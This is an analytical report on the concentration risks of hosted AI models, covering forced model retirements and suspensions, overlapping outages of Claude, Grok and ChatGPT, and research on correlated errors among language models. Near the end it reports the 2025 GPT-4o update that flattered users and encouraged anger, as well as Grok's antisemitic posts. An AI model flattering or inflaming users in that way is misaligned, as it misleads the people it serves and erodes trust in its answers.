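The suspension also came before many companies could build Fable 5 into their products. In *When the Model Retires*, Hyungjin Lukas Kim of Myongji University (2026) studied what happens when providers retire older models on a schedule, examining thousands of software changes in public projects that had used models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In 94% of them, developers had written the model's name directly into the source code, so somebody had to edit the program before it could use another model.

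Switching to a replacement model was easy for most programs. If a program only sent instructions to a model, the typical change added six lines of code. If a company had trained its own variant of the retired model, the typical change added almost 700 lines, because the replacement had to be trained too. Some programs also hid the failure from their users, including one that kept identifying every dog as a golden retriever.

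### Access that ended by decision

According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the suspension of Fable 5 was the first time a government intervention took a model away from the general public. In other cases, providers and customers have ended access for their own reasons.

| Decision | Date | Who decided | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cuts the coding company Windsurf's direct supply of Claude | June 2025 | Provider | Under five days, according to Windsurf |
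| OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 7 August 2025 | Provider | None |
| Anthropic bars companies under majority Chinese ownership | September 2025 | Provider | None |
| US government orders its agencies to stop using Claude | 27 February 2026 | Customer | Months, for the wider blacklist |
| Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | Government | Hours |

Windsurf lost its direct supply of Claude amid reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf still had some capacity from other companies that host Claude, and its users could enter keys from their own Anthropic accounts. Other sellers could help because Anthropic had restricted one customer but left the model on the market. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf regained its access in July under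 a different buyer.

Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership cut off access for companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other regions Anthropic does not serve, even if those companies operated elsewhere. Like the June 2026 order, the rule excluded customers because of a foreign connection. But Anthropic could enforce its own rule without disabling a model for everyone, because a provider can check a company's ownership when opening or reviewing its account, at least if the company answers truthfully.

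OpenAI removed GPT-4o on the day it launched GPT-5, which it considered a better replacement. Many users disagreed and complained. The next day Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said paying subscribers would get the old model back, and they did within days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) argues that people develop habits and expectations around a particular model that may not transfer to another that performs the same functions. Hua's developers could move to Opus 4.8 with little visible loss, but someone who valued GPT-4o for its conversational style had no equivalent. Benchmarks are a poor guide to whether a fallback will satisfy that person.

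Ordinary retirements are the most common provider decisions of this kind, and they come with notice, but the notice often doesn't help. Kim estimates that developers made 82% of their changes away from retired models after the shutdown date. The share was 89% for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. That service required developers to rewrite more of their code, which may have encouraged them to plan, but across other retirements, longer notice also went with fewer late changes. Not all the late changes followed a breakdown. Kim's reviewers classed 40% as repairs to working products and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault.

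In the Pentagon case, the customer ended the relationship, not the vendor. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Any customer may change suppliers, but only a government can make its contractors change too, so for the contractors this was a government decision.

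One of the government's arguments resembles one made in the debate over Chinese inverters. Its lawyer, Eric Hamilton, told the court that Anthropic might manipulate its software so that it no longer worked as the military expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*. The military was still using Claude at that point, mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System, even though it feared the vendor's control over the model and had publicly resolved to stop using it.

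Judge Rita Lin, who had blocked the measures in that earlier ruling, struck down the designation on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), and called the record behind its actions "slim". Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government was expected to fight the ruling. The courts took six months to reach that judgment, about ten times as long as Fable 5 was unavailable. A customer who loses access to a model because of a government order can sue, as Legion did, but will need a fallback long before the court decides.

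## AI services that fail on the same day

A government order cut customers off from Fable 5 in June. On Thursday 3 September 2026, three rival AI services failed within an hour and a half of each other, apparently without anyone deciding to shut them down. Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok began to fail shortly before 9:30 a.m. Eastern time, and OpenAI's ChatGPT followed at 10:43. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) notes that such outages are common but rarely hit all three services at once.

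The outages may have overlapped by chance, the companies may share a supplier, or users of one failed service may have overloaded the next. The public evidence best fits a mix of these explanations, in which Claude and Grok probably shared a supplier and ChatGPT probably failed separately.

### Three outages in one morning

| Service | Began | Ended | What failed | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
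| Claude | 9:23 am | 12:16 pm | Seven models | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 9:30 am | 1:07 pm | Website, apps, Grok on X, and connections for other companies' software | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex, a coding tool | 10:43 am | Fix by 11:17 am, incident closed 12:55 pm | 15 parts of ChatGPT and four of Codex | A "routing error" |

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports when Claude's errors began and how Anthropic explained them, and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports how long Grok's outage lasted. OpenAI gave its explanation to WIRED. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI's status page recorded a further period of errors after the first fix. All three services therefore had problems at the same time for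 at least 34 minutes and at most about an hour and a half.

Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026), which copies Anthropic's status posts, lists the affected models as Mythos 5.1 and 5, Fable 5.1 and 5, and Opus 5, 4.8 and 4.6. By 11:25 only Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, the usual fallback in June, were still failing. Switching to another model from the same provider is little help when the provider's machines fail.

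Some services kept working. Sonnet 5, a Claude model, was not on the list of affected models, although it had a separate 19-minute fault earlier that morning. OpenAI's incident covered ChatGPT and Codex but apparently not the API, which other companies' programs use to reach its models. An insurer's claims software built on an OpenAI model may therefore have run normally while the insurer's staff could not open ChatGPT.

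### How much overlap would chance produce?

Suppose three services are each down 1% of the time, independently of one another. All three would be down at once for one millionth of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), or about 32 seconds a year.

The companies' own figures make chance look even less likely. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the uptime the two companies published for the 90 days to early September, which was 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. It has no figure for Grok. If Grok's uptime was 99.5%, all three would be down together by chance for 0.0036 × 0.006 × 0.005 of the time, or an average of about 3.4 seconds a year. If outages last two hours on average, a typical three-way overlap lasts about 40 minutes, so one would happen roughly every 700 years.

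That seems to rule out coincidence, but the result depends heavily on what counts as "down". Uptime percentages average over many models and types of customer. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (2026) instead added up how long the providers' incidents had lasted, and found about 282 hours for Anthropic and 80 for OpenAI in a month of 672 hours. At those rates, chance alone would give Claude and ChatGPT up to 34 hours of simultaneous incidents in that one month. Adding a Grok that is down 0.5% of the time gives about 2.2 hours a year for all three, which is enough for a morning like 3 September every year. (IsDown counted no incidents at all for Grok's maker that February.)

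Most of those incidents were minor, so 2.2 hours is surely too high for outages that make the news, and 3.4 seconds is too low. The September overlap is somewhere in between. Pulsetic classed Claude's incident as major. Its *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026) labels ChatGPT's as minor, although complaints about ChatGPT on the outage-tracking site Downdetector peaked at more than 35,000 in the United States.

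Failing on the same day is even weaker evidence. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports an analysis of Downdetector complaints that counted 51 high-disruption days across four AI apps in the first quarter of 2026. A day counted as high-disruption if an app drew more than ten times its usual number of complaints. Claude had 39 of these days, which is 43% of the quarter, so a high-disruption day for any other app would have a 43% chance of also being one for Claude even if the problems were unrelated.

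Independence is also a doubtful assumption even for companies with no supplier in common. Demand is highest during American working hours, and engineers make most of their changes then, so outages probably cluster in the same part of the week. If every outage fell within the same third of the week, the expected three-way overlap would be nine times as long. People would also have been just as struck by a different trio, such as one with Gemini in place of Grok. Warren reported in *ChatGPT is back online after an outage* that users had trouble with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity on a Tuesday in June 2024. Two such mornings in little more than two years are very hard to reconcile with an estimate of one in 700 years, but the uptime figures could just as easily be wrong as the assumption of independence.

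So a tiny calculated probability does not prove a common cause. Evidence about who depends on whom is worth much more.

### The Memphis computing centre

SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" for the Memphis outage, according to Bell's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic is one of these partners. In May it agreed to use more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that the agreement covers the whole site. A second, larger data centre in the city serves Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Since Anthropic had taken all of Colossus 1, an outage that stopped Grok probably involved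 Colossus 2, where both Claude and Grok run.

The fullest explanation came about a week later in 杨's *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, an article on a Chinese business site that draws on reporting by The Information. According to the article, construction work accidentally hit a power line, and the outage affected Anthropic and Google, which both rent capacity from SpaceX. This account is second-hand, and Anthropic's spokesperson did not mention an outside supplier, although six days earlier the company had blamed another fault on "an upstream cloud provider".

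Still, Claude and Grok began to fail seven minutes apart, and SpaceXAI admitted that partners were affected. Claude users saw overload messages, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). A provider that suddenly loses some of its machines would produce such messages, because the remaining machines have to handle the same number of requests. A shared supplier is the best explanation for these two outages, though Anthropic has not confirmed it.

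No public information connects ChatGPT with Memphis. Much of the coverage blamed a Microsoft cloud region in the eastern United States that all three services reportedly used, but Notebookcheck found no failure there in Microsoft's record for that day. A routing error can also happen without an outside cause. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 14 July it changed its own traffic settings and accidentally sent too many ChatGPT users to a small part of its capacity. The website failed for some users for about 40 minutes, much as it did in September.

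If Claude and Grok failed from one cause, the only coincidence is that ChatGPT also failed during the roughly three hours when they were down. OpenAI logged 36 incidents in July and 19 in August, so the chance of one starting in a random three-hour window was 7% to 14%. Many of these incidents were smaller than the September outage, which lowers the odds, perhaps to a few percent, but coincidences with those odds are common.

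### When users move to the next service

The remaining explanation is overload. When one service fails, its users switch to a rival, and some companies' software does so automatically. Programs also retry failed requests, and a program that retries three times sends four requests instead of one. Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, warns that this traffic can overwhelm a service just as users start to depend on it as a backup.

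Switching is most dangerous when a large service fails and its users move to a small one. If the large service has ten times as many users as its rival and 5% of them switch, demand on the rival rises by half. If the small service fails instead and 5% of its users switch, demand on the large one rises by only 0.5%.

The order of the failures on 3 September does not fit the explanation that users leaving one failed service overloaded the next. Claude failed first, before another outage could have sent it extra users. ChatGPT failed last, but complaints about it peaked at around 25 times the number for Claude or Grok, which suggests that it is far too big to be overloaded by users of those services. Extra traffic might have exposed a weakness in OpenAI's routing, but OpenAI has not said so. It is more plausible that ChatGPT's failure slowed Claude's recovery, since it sent people looking for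 an alternative while Anthropic was still short of capacity.

Gemini is the better candidate. Tauschek, citing Ars Technica, describes a sharp rise in complaints and in failed requests to Google's model between about 10:45 and 11:15, almost exactly the half hour when ChatGPT was at its worst. Google did not report an outage. Outside monitoring services recorded the failed requests, so people blaming the wrong product could account for some of the complaints but not for the failures. A short surge of users and programs leaving ChatGPT would explain both. The trouble at the Memphis data centre fits the timing less well, because it had started more than an hour earlier.

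### Outages with a known shared cause

In two outages in late 2025, the common cause is not in doubt, because the supplier that failed explained what had happened.

According to Tauschek, a timing error in an automated system at AWS left one of its databases without a usable internet address in a single region in October 2025. Other AWS services needed that database, so the fault spread to those that start new computers, distribute traffic and check identities. Backlogs prolonged the outage after the database was repaired, and it lasted more than 14 hours in total. ChatGPT, Snapchat, Slack and Amazon's own products had problems. The AI search service Perplexity also went down, and its chief executive blamed AWS.

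Cloudflare's outage the following month had a different cause. The company stands between many websites and their visitors, where it speeds up traffic and filters out attacks. A change to a database doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare sent the file to its entire network, but it was too large for the software that handles traffic. The worst of the outage lasted just over three hours, and news reports at the time named ChatGPT and Claude among the services that people could not reach. The models themselves were presumably still working but, unlike Enercon's turbines, they were useless without a connection. Cloudflare's computers are spread around the world, which protects the company against local failures such as a fire, but in this case the same bad file went to all of them.

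When AWS or Cloudflare fails, shops, games and messaging services fail along with AI services. On 3 September, almost all the services that failed were AI services, and AWS, Microsoft's cloud and Cloudflare reported no major outage. This is strong evidence against a general cloud or network failure, but not against a failure in Memphis, where the known tenants are AI companies.

### Rivals that share a power line

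Using two AI suppliers protects a customer from outages only to the extent that the suppliers fail independently. A customer who paid for both Claude and Grok in September was buying from competing companies, but both services may have depended on the same power line.

The beta-factor model can be used to estimate how much a shared supplier adds to the time two services are down together. Suppose two services are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If they fail independently, a customer who can use either is without both for only 13 minutes a year. If a tenth of each one's downtime comes from a supplier they share, the customer is without both for about four and a half hours. The second service still avoids about 90% of the downtime, so it is well worth having, but a customer who assumed the failures were independent would have greatly underestimated the time without service.

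Services can also share a supplier indirectly, through several contracts. In June 2025, Google Cloud copied a faulty settings change around the world within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare, which sells some competing services, then lost several of its own, including one that runs AI models for customers. According to Tauschek, one of Cloudflare's storage systems relied on an outside supplier that had failed in the Google outage. A company that had bought from both Google and Cloudflare as a backup could have lost both at the same time.

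Before the Memphis outage, Anthropic had announced its deal and Epoch AI had listed the tenants of both data centres. Notebookcheck's view that it is almost impossible to tell from outside which providers share a dependency is therefore too pessimistic in this case. It is harder to find out which models run where, and how much spare capacity a provider has if one site fails. The answers also go out of date. A customer who checked in April 2026 would not have found the Colossus 1 agreement, because Anthropic signed it in May.

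The quality of the shared site matters too. According to 杨, people familiar with SpaceX's first two data centres told The Information that they had opened with a fraction of the backup equipment other large operators usually have, so one broken part could stop a whole cluster. SpaceX had built them very fast and meant to add the backups later. Its new managers are now installing more reserve power and cooling and want fuller tests before a site opens, even though this will probably slow construction. These changes should make another outage in Memphis less likely, but Claude and Grok will still share the site.

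## Copies of one model making the same mistake

When Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed in September 2026, users noticed at once because the services stopped answering. A hosted model can also keep answering and be wrong in the same way for every customer. Suppose 40 insurers use one model to summarise claims letters, and it tends to give the wrong accident date when a letter mentions two dates. All 40 will get the same kind of bad summary, and none will see an error message. A clerk who notices a wrong date will probably treat it as an isolated mistake.

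Copies of one AI model making the same mistake are like a solar fleet that keeps running on bad settings, which worried DNV more than a mass shutdown. Counting offline units would miss both the shared mistake and the bad settings.

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The best-known theoretical result about it is that a more accurate algorithm can leave the decision-makers who share it worse off, even without a fault, attack or unusual event.

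### Two firms, one ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or use an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

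A small example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. There are two equally good candidates and one weak one. A recruiter ranks the weak candidate first 20% of the time, second 30% of the time and last 50% of the time. The algorithm never ranks the weak candidate first, but it ranks them second half the time. A firm's chance of hiring a good candidate, averaged over hiring first and hiring second, is:

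| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses a recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 75% | 90% |
| Firm uses a recruiter | 72.5% | 76% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both use it, and each has a 75% chance of a good hire. If both had kept their recruiters, each would have had a 76% chance. The algorithm's first choice is always right, but whenever it ranks the weak candidate second, the firm that hires second hires that person. With two recruiters, the second firm gets a fresh opinion of the remaining candidates.

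Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. They prove that it can happen however accurate the recruiters are, if two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings have different people at the top, the top person on each ranking is better on average than the next person on it. This makes an independent ranking valuable. The other is that a firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, since a badly informed rival leaves better candidates behind.

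The proof uses the level of accuracy at which a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or a recruiter. In the example, both choices then give the firm a 72.5% chance. If both firms used recruiters, each would have a 76% chance, because neither would face a well-informed rival. A slightly more accurate algorithm is therefore worth adopting for each firm, but both end up worse off than if they had both used recruiters.

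The conditions do not always hold. They hold in the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In Plackett-Luce, another common model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case with 15 candidates in which the second firm did better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

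The losses in their examples are also small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average hire was worth 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another case the loss was about 4%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on the loss for any number of firms and sources of advice. If firms choose their sources freely and none could gain by switching, their hires together are worth at least half as much as under the best possible choice of sources.

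To see why, consider the people the firms would have hired under the best choice of sources. A rival now hires some of them first. If those people account for at least half the total value, the firms together still get at least half, because they have hired those people. Otherwise, more than half the value lies in people the firms could still hire by switching sources. Since no firm would gain by switching, the firms must already be getting at least that much value.

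The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Without the second assumption, there is no limit on the loss. Kleinberg and colleagues call the result "rather reassuring", but a guarantee that still allows half the value to be lost is not very reassuring by itself. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) gives a better reason for optimism. In its model, simply following a shared ranking can lead firms to interview the same applicants, and results improve drastically when firms use the ranking strategically instead.

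In all these models, customers compete for the same people. Two insurers summarising different letters do not compete in this way, so the paradox does not apply to them. The important questions for them are how often the AI model is wrong and whether a second model would be wrong in the same places.

### When two models are both wrong

The largest measurement of this is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public leaderboards, which give many models the same multiple-choice questions. The leaderboard from the company Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

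| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random choice among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

The chance levels differ because HELM's questions have three wrong answers each, while most of Hugging Face's have nine. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would by chance.

Some of the agreement came from shared origins. Two models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face, and a shared basic design added about 8 points on Hugging Face. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. According to the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies would choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, rising to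 about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they have no publicly stated connection. Either the two models are much more closely related than is publicly known, or the leaderboard has a mistake. A customer who bought both for safety may have gained almost no extra protection from the second.

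These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, and do not show how many such questions there were. Both numbers matter if a company uses one model to check another. Suppose each model is wrong 10% of the time and the company investigates whenever they disagree. If their errors were independent and they chose at random among three wrong answers, they would give the same wrong answer to about 0.3% of questions. If they were instead both wrong on 5% of questions and gave the same answer to 60% of those, the figure would be 3%, and nine times as many errors would get past the check.

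Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used models to grade other models. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often largest for models from the grader's own company.

The models in the study are old, and newer ones get many of these questions right. If models' mistakes have continued to overlap more as accuracy rises, today's models make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

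### Hard questions or shared flaws?

Models can also fail together because some questions are harder than others. If two models are each right 80% of the time, all questions are equally hard, and the models' errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of the questions. If instead neither model misses any of the easier half of the questions and each misses 40% of the harder half, both will be wrong on 8% of all the questions, even though each is still right 80% of the time and neither influences the other.

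Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this idea to the same two leaderboards. Garg also co-wrote the study of correlated errors, and Raghavan the 2021 hiring paper, so both were criticizing their own earlier work. The three researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. They treated every possible answer as a separate item, which also accounts for especially tempting wrong answers. On HELM, most of the apparent correlation between models then disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

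The choice of models also affects the result, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost unrelated, because the method rated any question they all missed as hard. The similarity between them became visible once the data included other companies' models, some of which got such questions right. Jo and colleagues conclude that monoculture is hard to measure precisely when it exists.

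A sufficiently flexible baseline can provably account for any pattern of agreement, so data can't settle whether models share flaws until someone decides how much agreement counts as normal. The question remains open for HELM. On Hugging Face, question difficulty could not explain all of the similarity between models. The models fell into two groups that matched their developers better than the subjects they were good at, which is fairly good evidence of shared flaws.

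The difference between a shared flaw and a question that is hard for every model matters less to a customer who wants a backup than to a researcher, because the backup fails either way. But the remedies differ. A model with different training may avoid a shared flaw, while a question that is hard for every model needs a person or some other kind of check.

### Three models forecast the future

The choice of baseline matters even more for *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study of forecasting. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro compares this with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and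 concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

The correlation doesn't support that conclusion, because both errors contain the same outcome and so move together even if the forecasts are unrelated. If two people each picked a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half the questions resolved as yes, the correlation between their errors would be 0.75, so 0.77 is close to what pure guessing would produce. The human figures probably come from a different kind of question. Kim and colleagues' résumé results have a milder form of this problem, because they compared each pair of models with the same human ratings.

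Spiro's better evidence is that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The Metaculus community was much more accurate than any of them.

Spiro also looked for signs that forecasters had adopted the models' biases, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards what the models would have said, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The test was weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, so they may be among the least likely people to copy a chatbot.

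### Who gets left out

The most common objection to algorithmic monoculture is that it shuts people out. If one employer's algorithm rejects an applicant, every other employer using that algorithm will presumably reject them too.

Kim and colleagues tested this using ratings that 20 models from five companies gave to real résumés and job descriptions. They simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every firm uses the same model, three quarters of applicants get no interview anywhere, however many firms there are. If 20 firms choose independently at random, only about 0.3% get none. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% got no interview, far fewer than with a single model but far more than with independent choices. Some of the 20% were probably unsuitable for the job, so rejecting them would not be a mistake.

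Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, found a similarly mixed result with 50 models and six prediction tasks. The models resembled each other, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the wording of the instructions also made a single model's predictions vary somewhat. Customers of one hosted model rarely give it identical instructions, so their copies may be slightly less likely to make the same mistakes.

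*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues for counting the people left without a job rather than counting interviews. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Firms with a shared ranking cannot all hire the same favourite, so they work down the list. Under separate algorithms, a candidate whom every firm ranks second can still end up without a job if each firm has a different favourite. A shared algorithm may change who is left out, and it could be worse for a group it is biased against, but it does not increase the number of people without a job.

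Kim and colleagues' simulations of a whole job market partly support this. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the applicants it favoured had several offers to choose from. Firms did best when they used the newest models from different companies. These models made more similar errors than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

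Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Several independent algorithms together hold more information than one does. They also try different options, while a single algorithm may drop a good candidate after an unlucky start and never collect the data that would reveal the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to discover which of two options is better.

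As a remedy, they propose an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines many separate judgments. In their hiring simulations, a shared average of all the firms' estimates beat both the separate estimates and an ordinary shared algorithm. They admit that an ensemble may be impractical, because someone still has to produce all the separate judgments. It would also leave every firm dependent on one service, a risk they do not address.

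The reply about a fixed number of jobs is convincing for hiring, but many uses of AI models have no such limit. If a model misses the same rare illness in a thousand patients, no other thousand patients get a correct diagnosis in exchange. A patient who seeks a second opinion from a doctor who uses the same model may also get the same answer. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to later work.

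### Training more than one model

A developer might try to avoid shared mistakes by training several models on the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when several models that answer yes or no, all trained on one dataset, can be about as unlikely to fail together as models trained on separate datasets. The answer depends on where the errors come from.

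Some shared errors come from gaps in the training data. Suppose a lender trains its models on the records of 1,000 randomly chosen borrowers, and one in 1,000 of all borrowers belongs to an unusual group that reliably repays its loans. There is a 37% chance that the records contain nobody from that group. If so, every model trained on them may reject the group's members, however many times the lender repeats the training. To reduce the chance of such a gap to 1%, the lender needs about 4,600 records. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data must grow with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the acceptable probability that all the models fail together.

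Other errors come from chance in the training process, such as the random numbers a developer uses to start it. Repeating the training with new random numbers can then help greatly. The proof applies to "replicable" training methods, for which the same random numbers usually lead to the same prediction even if the developer collects new data. Since the data hardly affect the prediction, the random numbers must account for most of the errors, so runs with different random numbers can make different errors.

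In the formula that Cohen and colleagues prove, q is the chance that a single run is wrong about a particular person, and ρ is the chance that new data would change a prediction made with the same random numbers. For k runs on one dataset,

Chance that all k runs are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

and this holds for at least a share 1 − √ρ of the datasets the developer might have collected. If q is 10% and ρ is 1%, the bound is 0.3^k. Five runs would then all be wrong about the person at most 0.24% of the time, for at least nine datasets in ten.

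Replicable methods need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues recommend splitting the data between the models instead, unless the developer wants replicability for other reasons. Their results don't cover models that produce text or that share an earlier stage of training, as many current models do. The results also offer no protection to customers who all use the same finished model, because even a thousand copies of it come from one training run, so k is still 1.

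### Updates that change everyone's answers

A provider can also introduce a new mistake everywhere at once. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users. It praised poor ideas, encouraged people's anger and supported impulsive decisions.

Users posted examples over the weekend. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. ChatGPT never went offline, so a monitor that only checked whether the service was available would have detected no problem.

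OpenAI later said it had changed several parts of the training, including using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a new way. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. User satisfaction is a poor way to detect flattery because flattery makes users more satisfied.

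A provider can change a model's behaviour without retraining it. In July 2025, xAI's Grok account on the social network X posted antisemitic messages. The company blamed a change to the software around the model. The change had been active for 16 hours. The posts were public, so people noticed quickly.

Less obvious faults can last much longer. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's systems made some of Claude's answers worse. One bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but 16% in the worst hour after a routine change at the end of August. Anthropic's tests did not clearly show the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. User complaints helped reveal it, but they were hard to interpret because the bugs affected different customers at different times.

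In these cases the provider could find the cause much more easily than any customer could, because it could compare answers across the fleet and knew what it had changed. An insurer, for example, sees only its own summaries, so if their quality drops, its staff may spend days looking for a fault in their own software.

### One weakness, many customers

A shared model also gives all its customers the same weak points. If a misleading document can make the model produce a false summary at one insurer, the same document will probably work at many of the other 39. Some insurers' instructions or checks may stop it, but nobody has to find a new weakness for each company. The flaw in Sungrow's cloud platform put so many installations at risk for the same reason.

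Customers also share the repairs. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 covered every customer without any work on their part, but its extra false alarms also affected all of them at once.

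## Does the argument carry over from inverters to AI models?

Inverter shutdowns worry grid operators and politicians because a maker's control channel might one day take down more than the maker's own customers. Applying the same worry to AI models takes an argument with five premises:

1. One party can stop or change every unit in a fleet.
2. That party may make a mistake, suffer an attack, have to obey a government, or follow its own commercial interest.
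3. Customers cannot keep running without it.
4. Substitutes cannot take over in time.
5. The joint loss harms a wider system, beyond the individual customers.

The conclusion that the vendor's reach endangers the wider system depends on all five. When Deye's permission check stopped an inverter in Costa Rica, the owner could not run it without Deye and had no substitute for 16 days. This was a disaster for one household, but nobody has shown that it harmed any grid.

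Financial regulators already use similar tests. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. According to its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the danger from an AI supplier depends on how critical its service is, how concentrated the market is, how easily customers can replace the supplier, and whether its failure would hit many institutions. Most of the evidence on dependence comes from finance, and hospitals or power companies may depend on AI more or less than banks do.

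### Reach and motive

A provider can reach every copy of its hosted model, directly or through the cloud companies that run it. An inverter maker can't reach all of its inverters, because some are offline and large solar farms usually block its access.

There are real cases for every motive in the argument. OpenAI misrouted its users by mistake, intruders used Viasat's commands to attack its customers' modems, the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, and Deye's shutdown followed the territories set in its sales agreements.

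But reach and motive alone give no reason to worry about AI models in particular, because almost any connected product would pass these two tests. The makers of phones, cars and payment terminals can also reach all their products and could send them a bad update.

A provider also has a strong incentive to keep its model running, because it loses money and customers during an outage. This should make deliberate shutdowns rare and accidental ones short. But this incentive is weak compared with a government order backed by criminal penalties.

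### Who can carry on alone?

An inverter can usually run without its maker's server, but the FSB notes that proprietary AI models may confine users to the vendor's infrastructure. Building a comparable model is too expensive for most financial firms, so they often have to use a supplier's model or go without generative AI.

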